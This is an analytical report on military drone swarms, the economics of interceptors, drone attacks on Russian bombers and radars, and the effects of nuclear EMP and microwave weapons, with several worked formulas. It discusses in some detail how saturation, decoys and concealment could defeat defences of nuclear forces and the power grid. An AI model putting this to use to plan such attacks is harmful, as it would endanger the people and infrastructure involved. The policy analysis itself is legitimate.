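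Use has since grown, although it is hard to tell how much of it involves swarming. *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026) reports that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. Fink and Westlake help develop such systems, and "supported" could include a single drone navigating on its own. In their account, an operator confirms each target. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a more modest system, in which one operator sends a group of cargo drones to the front without GPS and takes manual control of each for the last few minutes. The battalion using it doubled its deliveries within a month. As of August 2026, Veselov judged that neither Ukraine nor Russia had achieved true swarming at scale.

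Russia and Ukraine both attack with large numbers of drones rather than true swarms. Russia builds thousands of Shahed-type attack drones a month and sends them with unarmed decoys meant to use up Ukrainian ammunition. Ukraine now attacks on a similar scale. Associated Press' *Russia says its defenses intercepted over 1,300 Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that Russia claimed to have shot down 1,336 drones in one attack in November, the most it had ever claimed. ABC News' *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* (2026) reports that the defences were busy for hours and that some drones got through. Even the June 2025 raid on Russian bomber bases, which used 117 drones, relied on human planning, not swarming.

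Iran also relied on numbers. Scharre's essay, first published in *Foreign Affairs* on 23 June 2026 as *Losing the War of the Future*, reports that Iran used more than 4,400 drones, or about 113 a day, and 2,200 missiles in the 39-day war that began on 28 February. Iranian attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, hit several radars and killed seven US service members. Scharre attributes some of the most expensive losses, including a $300 million E-3 radar aircraft, to missiles rather than drones.

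The United States has demonstrated more swarm technology than it has fielded. In 2016 three fighter jets released more than 100 small drones, which the Pentagon said made collective decisions and closed gaps in their formation. According to Scharre, the Pentagon's 2023 Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems quickly but delivered hundreds. The United States now plans for 340,000 cheap drones by 2027, for more than $1 billion, while Ukraine makes four million a year. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that the United States does not yet have the substitutes for Chinese components that it would need to mass-produce autonomous drones.

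A demonstration on a Maryland farm shows how loosely companies use the word swarm. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, describes one operator launching five drones coordinated by software from Auterion. He marks five spots on an old tank and presses a button, and the drones fly the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank with chalk charges. The operator had already divided the targets among the drones, which is one of the harder jobs in a real swarm.

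In China's best-known demonstration, in December 2025, a large uncrewed aircraft called the Jiutian, which can carry 6,000 kilograms, released 100 smaller attack drones (Lailari, Chen and Pak, 2026, *EMP Weapons Expose PRC Military Vulnerability*). A carrier like this could bring short-range drones much closer to their targets, but the test does not establish that the drones could divide targets among themselves or replace losses. Israel claimed combat use as early as 2021, when officials said that a swarm had found and attacked militants in Gaza. Its armed forces appear to have said little about swarming since.

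Scharre argues that the United States can no longer count on technological dominance, because cheap drones and AI spread too quickly for any country to keep them to itself. This also matters for nuclear deterrence, since a superweapon has to be something rivals lack, which rules out ordinary drones. A state could still gain a decisive lead, at least for a while, in the software that coordinates drones or the factories that build them. Scharre doubts that such a lead would last, because he estimates that Chinese AI models are only a few months behind American ones.

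### The arithmetic of saturation

A large attack can succeed without any coordination if the defender runs out of ammunition. Suppose 500 drones attack a base that has 300 interceptors, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. On average the defender stops 240 drones (300 × 0.8), and the other 260 get through. Once the interceptors are gone, every additional drone gets through, so doubling the attack to 1,000 drones would almost triple the number that get through, to 760.

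As long as there are at least as many drones as interceptors,

drones that get through = drones launched − (interceptors × chance of success).

Even perfect interceptors would stop only 300 of the 500 drones, because the defender has only 300 to fire. Firing two at each drone raises the chance of stopping it to 96 per cent, but the defender could then engage only 150 drones and would stop about 144. To stop all 500, the defender would need about 625 interceptors on average, and enough time to see each miss and fire again.

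Decoys make the defender's job harder. If half of the 500 drones carried no warhead and the defender could not tell which, about 120 of the 240 drones it shot down would be decoys.

A swarm that can reassign its drones in flight can cover more targets after losses than the same number of drones with fixed targets. If an attacker assigned two of the 500 drones to each of 250 targets and the defender shot down 240 at random, about 58 targets would escape because both of their drones were lost. If the swarm could reassign the 260 survivors, they could cover all 250 targets, provided each could reach its new target and hit it. This advantage matters more to an attacker who must destroy nearly every target than to one raiding an oil refinery.

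Real defences have layers at different distances from the target, each with its own ammunition. Moscow's mayor said that about 600 drones flew towards his region in the November attack on Russia, and that defenders shot down 191 of them close to the city and most of the others farther out. Crews can also reload if the drones arrive over several hours. To saturate such a defence, the attacker has to concentrate its drones in time as well as in space.

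### What each side pays

Scharre puts the price of an Iranian Shahed at $35,000 but notes recent estimates as low as $7,000. The table compares the Shahed with three interceptors at the prices he gives, assuming that each interceptor works 80 per cent of the time, as in the example above.

| Interceptor | Price | Cost per drone destroyed | Compared with a $35,000 Shahed | Compared with a $7,000 Shahed |
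|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | $5 million | 143 times | 714 times |
| Coyote | about $125,000 | $156,250 | 4.5 times | 22 times |
| Merops | about $15,000 | $18,750 | half | 2.7 times |

A defender who shoots down Shaheds with Patriots spends far more than the attacker. With Merops interceptor drones, the two sides spend close to the same amount, and which side spends less depends on which estimate of the Shahed's price is right. These comparisons exclude the cost of radars, launchers and crews, as well as the value of whatever the drone would have hit. A defender who fired 60 Patriots to save a $300 million aircraft would still have spent less than the aircraft was worth.

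A defender can run out of interceptors before it runs out of money. Scharre reports that the United States used roughly half of its Patriot missiles in the war with Iran, along with 50 to 80 per cent of the interceptors for THAAD, its system against longer-range ballistic missiles. Replacing them will take years.

### Ways of stopping drones

Guns fire the cheapest ammunition, but they reach a few kilometres at best and each can aim at only one drone at a time. Protecting a whole country would take an enormous number of guns. They work best as a last layer of defence around a few important sites.

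Interceptor drones cover more ground at a price the defender can afford. They must be fast enough to catch their targets, which is harder now that Russia has jet-powered Shaheds. Many also depend on a data link. An earlier edition of *Ukraine Drone Brief* by Kryzhanivska (2026) describes how new speed restrictions on Starshield, an American military satellite service, affected Ukrainian crews hunting Russian drones in November. After three days, every mission that used the service had reportedly failed.

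Jamming can affect many drones at once and uses no ammunition. It works well against drones that rely on radio commands from a pilot or on satellite navigation, and much less well against those that can finish the attack using their own cameras. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands without any radio signal to jam. Jamming could still cut the links between drones in a swarm, forcing each drone to operate alone.

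Lasers use electricity instead of missiles, so each shot is cheap. Ukraine's Blysk laser has shot down its first jet-powered Russian drone. But a laser has to hold its beam on one spot until it burns through, and cloud, smoke and rain weaken the beam. Suppose a laser has a range of two kilometres and needs four seconds for each drone, including the time to aim at the next. It could destroy ten drones approaching at 180 kilometres an hour before the rest arrived, but only three at 500 kilometres an hour.

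High-power microwave weapons, which direct intense radio energy at electronics, come closest to defeating swarms because one pulse can hit many drones. Lailari and colleagues report that in an August 2025 test, the American company Epirus used its Leonidas system to disable all 49 drones with a single pulse. An enemy could, however, shield its drones or spread them out. Two such systems cost more than $44 million. The pulse can also damage the defender's own electronics if the weapon is fired near a city or a friendly unit.

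Defenders can also give drones less to hit. Scharre recommends more camouflage, more decoys and smaller groups of aircraft and troops spread over more places. These measures work even against drones that get past every defensive weapon. They help forces that can move or hide but do little for a large radar that has to stay in one place.

### Drones the size of a mouse

The millions of mouse-sized drones in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* would be much smaller than any of these, and he also imagines mosquito-sized ones that carry poison. A million drones is no longer outlandish. Kryzhanivska reports that Ukraine allocated about €30 billion for nine million drones in 2026, or about €3,300 each. Getting something that small to fly far and do damage when it arrives is the harder problem.

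Very small drones have little range or endurance. The Black Hornet 3, a pocket-sized military reconnaissance helicopter, weighs 33 grams. Its maker, Teledyne FLIR, lists a flight time of 25 minutes, a top speed of 21 kilometres an hour and a range of about two kilometres. Even if it flew in a straight line at top speed until the battery died, it would cover less than nine kilometres, and a headwind of 21 kilometres an hour would stop it from making any progress. The Crazyflie 2.1, a 27-gram research quadcopter, can lift about 15 grams but flies for only about seven minutes even without a load. Harvard's quarter-gram RoboBee flew without a power cable in 2019, but for less than a second and under lights brighter than sunlight.

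The range of a battery-powered aircraft in still air is roughly

range = *e* × *f* × *η* × (*L* ÷ *D*) ÷ *g*,

where *e* is the energy in each kilogram of battery, *f* is the battery's share of the total weight, *η* is the fraction of the energy that becomes useful thrust, *L* ÷ *D* is the ratio of lift to drag, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Size does not appear in the formula, but it matters because small wings and propellers are less efficient. Take a mouse-sized aircraft with wings, a good modern battery (900,000 joules per kilogram) making up 30 per cent of its weight, 40 per cent efficiency and a lift-to-drag ratio of four. It would fly about 44 kilometres. Doubling both the battery's energy and the lift-to-drag ratio would take it about 176 kilometres.

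Physics allows small drones to fly much farther. A ruby-throated hummingbird weighs less than a mouse and can cross the Gulf of Mexico, some 800 kilometres, without stopping. It burns fat, which holds about 40 times as much energy per gram as a good battery. No one has built an engine that small that uses fuel nearly as efficiently, but a large lead in AI might help solve this kind of problem.

A drone could also land and recharge. A solar panel seven centimetres square would produce about one watt in full sun, enough to refill a six-gram battery in an hour and a half. The drone would need more than a month to travel 1,000 kilometres at three nine-kilometre hops a day. It would have to survive the weather throughout, and if someone found even a few of the drones, the defender would have weeks to respond.

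Payload is a tighter limit. Ten grams of explosive is about one-eighteenth of the filling in a standard American hand grenade. It could kill a person, cut an exposed cable or wreck a small antenna, but it could not break open a missile silo. The drone must also carry its computer, and a Raspberry Pi 4 board, at about 46 grams, weighs more than the entire Black Hornet 3. Lighter chips exist, but every gram of computer, radio or solar panel leaves less weight for the battery and the explosive.

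A larger aircraft, truck or boat could carry tiny drones most of the way, much as the Jiutian carries its hundred drones. That would largely solve the range problem, but the defender could then look for the carrier, which would be much larger than the drones.

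## Drone attacks on nuclear forces

In June 2025, Ukraine used ordinary cargo trucks to carry small drones to the edges of Russian bomber bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. A year earlier, it had sent drones against two of the radars Russia uses to detect a nuclear attack. Russia's published doctrine allowed nuclear use in response to some attacks of this kind, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons after either operation.

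### Operation Spider's Web

The bomber attack, Operation Spider's Web, took about 18 months to prepare. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* describes how Ukrainian agents smuggled about 150 drones into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on the backs of trucks. Russian drivers, who apparently did not know what they were carrying, parked near the bases. On 1 June, after the agents had left the country, the cabin roofs opened by remote control and 117 drones took off, too close for air defences to react.

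CSIS estimates that each drone cost $600 to $1,000. All 117 would then have cost at most $117,000, slightly less than one Coyote interceptor, although the smuggling operation must have cost far more.

AI played a supporting role. Pilots outside Russia flew the drones remotely. The Security Service of Ukraine says in *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* that software kept some drones on a planned route after they lost their signal. CSIS thinks image recognition may have helped the pilots aim, but knows of no public confirmation that any drone attacked by itself. Better AI would have made the drones harder to stop if Russia had cut their links to the pilots, but it would have done little to help get the trucks into place, which was harder.

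### Counting the losses

Ukraine says it hit 41 aircraft and did more than $7 billion of damage. Independent estimates of the destruction are much lower.

| Who counted | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's security service | 41 | most of the 41 |
| A senior NATO official | 40 | 10 to 13 |
| US officials | up to 20 | about 10 |
| CyberBoroshno, from drone video | 22, possibly 23 | not given |
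| Dnipro Osint, from satellite images | not given | 15, including critically damaged |
| Russian government | some damaged | none |

Novaya Gazeta Europe's *NATO says Ukrainian drone operation destroyed 10 to 13 Russian planes* (2025) reported the NATO estimate, and The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* collected the two analysts' counts. The Moscow Times' *Russia Faces Struggle to Replace Bombers Lost in Ukrainian Drone Strikes* (2025) reported the Russian denial and noted that Russian military bloggers wrote of about a dozen aircraft lost or badly damaged.

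The best-supported estimate is that twelve aircraft were destroyed. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) identified seven Tu-95MS long-range bombers, four shorter-range Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo plane. All twelve were at two of the four bases Ukraine attacked. Video shows drones hitting aircraft at the other two bases, but satellite images show no significant damage there. Some warheads may have failed to explode, or done damage too slight to see from space. Russia also made the losses harder to count by cleaning up parking areas and moving in replacement aircraft, according to the open-source analysts at Tochnyi.

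The seven Tu-95s matter most for the nuclear balance. Russia had about 52 of them before the attack, so it lost roughly 13 per cent. But those seven were only 1.3 per cent of the 540 long-range launchers of all kinds that Russia listed in its last New START declaration, in 2022. It probably lost no nuclear warheads, because its bombers do not normally carry them, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*. The loss to Russia's conventional bombing campaign was heavier and will last longer. Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, estimates that Russia builds one strategic bomber a year and would need at least seven years to replace those it lost.

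### The attacks on early-warning radars

The radar attacks did less physical damage but worried American officials more. On 22 May 2024, Ukrainian drones struck a radar station at Armavir, near the Black Sea, and damaged at least one of its two radars. The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* (2024) said it appeared to be the first attack of its kind on a site linked to Russia's strategic defence. A second attack, at Orsk, some 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory, left signs of fire around the site but no visible damage to the radar.

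Ukrainian officials said the radars were monitoring Ukraine's forces and weapons. *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition on Ukraine’s Using* (Acton, 2024) found little military benefit in either attack. The Armavir radar covered only a small part of the war zone, including Crimea, and the Orsk radar was too far away to cover any of it. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reported that the United States formally expressed concern to Ukraine. Russia might have concluded that Washington had ordered the attacks to blind it before a nuclear strike.

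### Why Russia did not use nuclear weapons

When Ukraine attacked the radars, Russian doctrine already allowed nuclear use in response to a non-nuclear attack on nuclear command and control. The version Russia adopted later in 2024 also covers attacks on critical infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response, and reliable warning that aircraft, missiles or drones have been launched en masse and have crossed the Russian border. The Spider's Web drones took off inside Russia, so this last condition did not strictly apply. But Ukraine has since sent more than a thousand drones into Russia in a single attack, by Russia's count, and Russia has not responded to that with nuclear weapons either.

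Russia's deputy foreign minister threatened an "asymmetrical response" to the radar attacks. After Spider's Web, the government said it had lost no aircraft and would repair the damage. Denying any serious loss left it under less pressure to retaliate.

Starchak's broader explanation is that Russia aims its nuclear doctrine at the United States and a possible global war, not at a local conflict. He also argues that Russia's bombers had become legitimate targets because Russia uses them to launch cruise missiles at Ukraine, which makes them conventional weapons in practice. A year earlier, Acton had predicted that Russia would show restraint because a nuclear response to the radar attacks would be grossly disproportionate. He thought Russia was more likely to make threats or raise the alert level of its nuclear forces, but he considered even a small increase in the risk of nuclear war unacceptable.

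Both cases support the worry that a victim might hesitate before answering a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. They are much weaker evidence of how Russia would respond to an attack large enough to disarm it. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and it destroyed about one launcher in 80. If the United States began destroying launchers by the dozen, Russian leaders would have to assume that nuclear missiles might follow. American leaders might reason the same way. Acton points out that the first Trump administration explicitly warned that it might use nuclear weapons if anyone attacked American warning radars.

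An attacker could also misjudge how much a victim will tolerate, because a victim that showed restraint after past attacks may not do so after the next one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that autonomous weapons could do great damage without obviously crossing a nuclear red line, until the victim resorted to military force to stop them.

### Which nuclear forces drones can reach

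Bombers parked in the open are the easiest targets because aircraft are fragile and full of fuel. The day after Spider's Web, General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, acknowledged that Americans might wonder what they would do in Russia's place.

A submarine in port is as easy to find as a parked bomber but much tougher, so a small drone would be unlikely to sink it. Damage that kept it from sailing could still matter more than the loss of several aircraft, because each Russian missile submarine carries 16 missiles, more than twice the number of long-range bombers destroyed in Spider's Web. Some submarines would be poor targets. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that two of Russia's 13 are usually under maintenance and that Russia has no warheads to spare for them.

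Mobile launchers are exposed in garrison. Construction has stalled at some Russian garrisons, so whole brigades have had to keep their equipment on temporary concrete pads, with some support vehicles under camouflage nets. Once the launchers leave and hide, an attacker has to find them again.

Radars and radio antennas need a clear path for their signals, so militaries cannot hide them or put them underground. The damage at Armavir confirms that drones can reach them. Destroying them leaves the missiles intact but could delay or prevent the order to fire.

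Small drones could not break open a closed silo or reach a submarine on patrol. The United States keeps all its land-based missiles in silos, so a drone attack could threaten only its submarines in port and its bombers, which account for just under a quarter of the warheads assigned to its long-range forces.

### Sabotaging a whole arsenal

Situational Awareness describes mouse-sized drones that would sabotage nuclear forces. Their small payload would be a bigger problem than their number. Russia has about 400 land-based launchers, missile submarines and bombers in all, so a million drones would allow about 2,500 for each. If each drone carried ten grams of explosive, 2,500 would deliver only 25 kilograms to the outside of a silo door. Larger drones could carry more but would be harder to hide.

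Secrecy becomes harder to keep as the numbers grow. If each of *n* hidden drones independently has a chance *q* of discovery before the attack, then

chance that nobody finds any = (1 − *q*)^*n*.

Suppose *q*, the chance that any one drone leads to discovery, is one in 1,000. With 117 drones, the attacker has an 89 per cent chance of avoiding discovery. With 10,000 drones, the chance falls to about one in 22,000. To have an even chance of hiding a million drones, the attacker would have to reduce *q* to about one in 1.4 million.

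The formula exaggerates the risk if many drones share a hiding place, because the number of hiding places then matters more than the number of drones. A guard who found one small drone might also not realize what it was for. But since June 2025 every nuclear-armed state has known what to look for. *Ucraina a încercat un nou atac precum cel care a decimat flota* (Jucan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Russia's security service, the FSB, said it had foiled a similar plot against two air bases. The claim could be propaganda, but guards would be more alert to a second attempt than they were to the first.

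Ukraine also chose the date of its attack, so it had to keep the secret only until then. A state that wanted the option of disarming a rival in a future crisis might have to keep its drones hidden for years, while their batteries aged and the rival moved its forces. It would need to know that the drones still worked, but every radio message from them would risk revealing them.

The drones would also all have to strike at nearly the same time. Russia keeps its silo and submarine missiles ready to launch within minutes, so the first explosions could trigger the retaliation that the attack was meant to prevent. Spider's Web was well planned and took Russia by surprise, yet losses are confirmed at only two of the four bases. That was a major success for Ukraine, but an attack meant to disarm Russia would fail if it missed half its targets.

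AI could improve the planning of a drone attack and let the drones coordinate with less radio traffic, but the target country would probably have capable AI too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a decisive advantage may depend on being far ahead of competitors, who could narrow the gap by stealing AI models. A rival only slightly behind could use its own AI to search for intruders. Spying is the more believable part of Aschenbrenner's scenario, because a tiny drone that only watches a garrison needs no explosive and might help an attacker track launchers after they leave.

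### Cheap protection, slowly adopted

A solid roof protects well against small drones. During Spider's Web, one drone hit an earth-covered shelter at the Belaya base in Siberia, and Tochnyi found only superficial burn marks. The bombers had no such shelters, although Russian commanders had discussed building them since 2022. Starchak blames bureaucracy, a wish to keep the aircraft ready to move quickly, and an assumption that nobody would dare attack part of the nuclear triad. A few days before the attack, officials showed the defence minister a model of a semi-open fabric hangar, which would not have stopped the drones.

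Russia has been slow to build shelters for its bombers since then. 凤凰网's *俄军将10架图-160、37架图-95MS集中部署远东乌克兰卡基地* (2026), a Chinese summary of Ukrainian analysis, reports that Russia planned up to 20 hardened shelters at Engels, its main bomber base in the west, but had built only the frames by October 2026. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Knocks Out Two of Russia’s Irreplaceable Tu-95 Strategic Bombers* reports that drones flying from Ukraine disabled two more Tu-95s there in July and August.

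Russia has done more to protect some of its other nuclear forces. In 2025 it reportedly put up anti-drone nets at Rybachy, a nuclear submarine base on the Pacific. It is also fitting its silo complexes with automated grenade launchers and remote-controlled machine guns, as part of a programme that began before Spider's Web.

Large bombers are harder to disperse than most aircraft. Starchak counts about 100 military airfields in Russia but only four suitable for basing these bombers permanently. After earlier attacks on Engels, Russia had moved some of them to Belaya and to Olenya in the Arctic, the two bases where Spider's Web then destroyed them.

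Russia has now largely stopped dispersing its bombers and instead bases them far from Ukraine. Defense Express' *Moving All 10 Tu-160s, 37 Tu-95MS Bombers to russia's Ukrainka Air Base*, published in November 2026, reports 47 bombers at one airfield in the Far East, almost four-fifths of the fleet that Kristensen and colleagues estimated in the spring. The bombers are probably parked in the open. A Ukrainian air force spokesman quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Strikes Put Russia’s Strategic Bomber Fleet on the Run* said that they can return to European Russia within half a day, so they can still take part in the war.

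The move protects the bombers from drones launched in Ukraine, but not from drones hidden in a truck nearby. It also makes them more vulnerable to a nuclear-armed attacker, who could destroy all 47 with a single warhead unless they took off first. Starchak doubts that Russia's warning system is good enough to give their crews time to take off.

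## Electromagnetic pulse and microwave weapons

Small drones cannot break open a missile silo, but the missile inside depends on electronics, as do the radars, radios and computers that link it to the national leadership. An electromagnetic pulse can damage electronics from a distance. Nuclear weapons that explode high above the ground produce the most powerful pulses. Non-nuclear weapons, most of which direct a beam of microwaves, have a much shorter range.

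### How a nuclear burst makes a pulse

A nuclear explosion releases gamma rays. If the weapon explodes above about 30 kilometres, the gamma rays that travel down are absorbed mostly 20 to 40 kilometres above the ground, where the air becomes dense enough to stop them. There they knock electrons out of air molecules at close to the speed of light. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, and the turning electrons give off radio waves. These waves travel downwards at the same speed as the gamma rays, so the waves from successive layers of air add up to one sharp pulse.

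The strength of the pulse is also limited, because each fast electron frees thousands of slower ones as it collides with the air, and these make the air conduct electricity, which weakens the field. Vermeer (2025), in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, writes that above a certain explosive power the field levels off near 50,000 volts per metre. An attacker would also have to wait between bursts for the air to recover, and nobody knows how long. Vermeer draws mainly on Savage, Gilbert and Radasky (2010), *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact*, a technical report on the threat to the American power grid.

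This sharp pulse is the first of three parts, which engineers call E1, E2 and E3. The figures below come from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an electricity industry research body, as reported in Horton's (2019) *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* and Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*.

| Part | Timing | Greatest strength on the ground | Main effect |
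|---|---|---|---|
| E1, fast | Rises in 2.5 billionths of a second | 50,000 volts per metre | Damages or upsets electronics |
| E2, intermediate | From a millionth to a hundredth of a second | 100 volts per metre | Resembles nearby lightning, with little damage expected |
| E3, slow | From one second to several minutes | Tens of volts per kilometre | Overheats transformers and can black out a region |

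E1 damages electronics through wires and other conductors, which act as antennas. At 50,000 volts per metre, a conductor one centimetre long picks up about 500 volts, enough to destroy some small components. A device is in more danger when attached to a long cable than when nothing is plugged into it.

E3 is caused by disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field. The expanding fireball pushes the field aside, and the field then returns. Later, the heated upper air rises and disturbs it again. These slow changes drive currents through the ground and through long power lines. E3's electric field is measured in volts per kilometre and is about a million times weaker than E1's, but 35 volts per kilometre along a 300-kilometre line adds up to 10,500 volts. The resulting current flows almost steadily in one direction. Transformers are built for alternating current, so this current magnetises their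 cores too strongly, heats them and destabilises the voltage of the surrounding grid.

The pulse reaches everything in sight of the burst. From 200 kilometres up, the horizon is almost 1,600 kilometres away, so the pulse covers about 7.8 million square kilometres, roughly the area of the contiguous United States. But most places in that area receive much less than the peak field. Vermeer estimates that a burst must be below 100 kilometres to produce the peak field on the ground, and that only about 100,000 square kilometres would then receive more than three-quarters of it. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 bursts. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) says that explosions below 30 kilometres have only local effects, within a radius of 5 to 16 kilometres.

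### The tests of 1962

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. According to Power Magazine, the pulse knocked out 36 strings of streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,450 kilometres away, and set off burglar alarms. Most of the islands' lights stayed on. The explosion also left a belt of energetic electrons around the Earth, which crippled several satellites over the following months. Any state that repeated the test would risk its own satellites as well as its enemy's.

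Soviet high-altitude tests over Kazakhstan in 1961 and 1962 reportedly damaged communications, power supplies and safety devices. Soviet scientists later described a burst in October 1962 that blew the fuses along 570 kilometres of overhead telephone line and shut down a buried power cable about 1,000 kilometres long. The Soviet bursts took place over land with long lines directly beneath them, which probably explains why they did more damage than Starfish Prime.

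Both countries agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere and in space in 1963, so nobody has exposed a modern power grid or computer network to a real nuclear pulse. Microchips fail at much lower voltages than the vacuum tubes common in 1962. But manufacturers now protect many devices against static electricity, and Vermeer notes that this would also give some protection against E1. The disagreement over what a pulse would do today comes partly from uncertainty about how these two changes balance out.

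### The dispute over the power grid

The US Congress established a commission on the EMP threat in 2001. The commission and its supporters warned that a high-altitude burst could cause a national blackout lasting months or years, with catastrophic loss of life as water, food and medical supplies failed. Its chairman, William Graham, argued in 2017 that even a weapon of 10 to 20 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, could threaten unprotected systems. If he was right, a state with a few simple warheads could cripple the United States.

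EPRI tested the claim in a three-year study with 63 American utilities. Its engineers first calculated the voltages that a pulse would produce in a substation's cables, then applied similar voltages to the relays that protect the grid. Horton, who presented the results, reported that the cables picked up more voltage than expected and that relays failed at lower voltages than expected. But relays exposed only to the field in the air did better than expected, and a control house with metal on all six sides protected them adequately.

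For E3, EPRI modelled bursts over 11 possible targets, with a field of 35 volts per kilometre. It found that widespread damage to large transformers was unlikely but that regional voltage collapse was possible. Its earlier study of E3 alone had similar results, with some blackouts covering several states or more but none covering the whole country. When EPRI combined E1 and E3 in the 2019 study, it again found a regional blackout but no national one. This matters because utilities outside the blackout could help restart the grid.

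In its 2019 study, EPRI expected recovery to take about as long as after other big blackouts, provided that utilities first protected their equipment against E1. But George Baker, an engineer who favours stronger protection, told the Senate that year that no regulation required civilian utilities to do so, and that power stations could not easily recover the cost.

Critics also disputed the tests. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) objected that EPRI's relays had failed less often than those in the commission's tests and that EPRI had not modelled the worst case. It warned that a government that relied on the study would leave the grid without effective protection. The review began at a meeting of nearly 200 military, government, academic and industry specialists, according to OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic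 Pulse Threats to America’s Electric Grid* (2019).

However, in a later Sandia National Laboratories report, *Modeling Framework for Bulk Electric Grid Impacts from HEMP E1 and E3*, Pierre, Krofcheck and colleagues note that no single burst produces both the strongest E1 and the strongest E3, and that the areas they affect may overlap only slightly. A model that combines the two worst cases therefore exaggerates the damage.

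Outsiders can't settle the matter, partly because, as Practical Engineering's *How Would a Nuclear EMP Affect the Power Grid?* (2022) points out, the best research is classified. EPRI's tests are the most detailed in public, but the utilities that took part would have to pay for any protection. A regional blackout seems the best estimate for a single burst. The estimate is much less secure for a large nuclear power that used several, and for everything connected to the grid. EPRI had examined only the transmission system, and in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, Horton warned readers not to conclude that it had "solved the HEMP problem". (HEMP is the usual abbreviation for high-altitude EMP.)

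### How far a microwave beam reaches

A high-power microwave weapon generates its pulse with electrical equipment and sends it through an antenna. It needs no nuclear material and can fire repeatedly. Its main weakness is that the beam spreads as it travels.

Suppose a weapon transmits power *P*, in watts. The antenna concentrates it in one direction by a factor *G*, the gain. At distance *d*, the power passing through each square metre is *P* × *G* ÷ (4π*d*²). Converting that power into an electric field gives

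field strength ≈ √(30 × *P* × *G*) ÷ *d*,

in volts per metre, with *d* in metres. A gigawatt, or one billion watts, is about the output of a large nuclear power station, although a microwave weapon transmits it only in very short pulses. The table uses one gigawatt and a gain of 1,000.

| Distance | Field strength (volts per metre) | Share of the 50,000-volt nuclear standard |
|---|---|---|
| 110 metres | 50,000 | all of it |
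| 1 kilometre | 5,500 | about one-ninth |
| 10 kilometres | 550 | about one-ninetieth |
| 100 kilometres | 55 | about one nine-hundredth |

The weapon would need more than 800,000 times as much power to match the nuclear standard at 100 kilometres. The comparison is inexact, because microwaves enter equipment through small gaps and antennas more than through long cables, and a weaker field may be enough to disrupt a particular chip. But the power gap is so large that a microwave weapon cannot replace a nuclear burst over a wide area.

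A narrower beam extends the range without extra power but covers less space. With a gain of 1,000, the beam is roughly 125 metres wide at one kilometre, so the operator would have to sweep it across drones spread over a wider front.

News reports sometimes give a field strength without the distance at which it applies. In *China’s energy weapon fires thousands of intense pulses in tests and survives*, Chen describes a compact Chinese laboratory weapon with pulses as intense as those from a nuclear explosion, and Asia Times reports a field of 80,000 volts per metre. The one-gigawatt weapon in the table would exceed that figure at 60 metres, but the comparison with a nuclear weapon holds only close to the antenna.

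### Weapons in service and on test

The best-documented microwave weapons defend a small area against drones. Epirus's Leonidas, which disabled 49 drones with one pulse in 2025, has a range of up to two kilometres, according to *China’s powerful new microwave weapon system can destroy drone swarms within 3km* (2026), a *South China Morning Post* article reprinted in The Star. Scoles (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms* that an Army prototype based on Leonidas brought down all 12 drones in a demonstration in New Mexico in June 2026. In both tests, the defenders knew that drones were coming, and Scoles cautions that such weapons have long fallen short of their promise in combat.

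The Pentagon has picked five American bases for a trial of how directed-energy weapons perform against drones in everyday use. *Pentagon Selects Four Directed-Energy Systems for Counter-Drone Pilot Program* (2026) lists one microwave system, Leonidas, and three lasers. The general in charge said there was "no silver bullet" against drones. The Marine Corps has separately ordered a vehicle-mounted microwave weapon from Epirus for point defence, the protection of one site or unit, according to Aviation Week's *USMC Orders New Epirus High-Power Microwave Counter-UAS System* (2026).

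China's Hurricane 3000 is a larger, truck-mounted weapon. Its maker, the state-owned Norinco, says it can stop small drones and swarms more than three kilometres away. The Star gives a range of two kilometres for the smaller Hurricane 2000. *New Breakthroughs Empower the Hurricane-3000* (Suprani, Burke and Plantenga, 2026), a commercial intelligence briefing, cites a reported peak power of two gigawatts. With that power and an assumed antenna gain of 1,000, the field at three kilometres would be about 2,600 volts per metre. That makes the claimed range believable against an unshielded drone, but it remains the manufacturer's claim.

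Carrying the weapon to the target avoids most of the range problem. The United States put a microwave weapon on a cruise missile under its CHAMP programme in 2012, and tested an improved version, HiJENKS, in 2022. Lailari and colleagues give no range for either beam, but write that HiJENKS could hit several targets in one flight. HiJENKS reportedly flies on a version of the JASSM missile that can travel more than 900 kilometres. For such a weapon, the missile's range and ability to get past air defences matter more than the beam's range.

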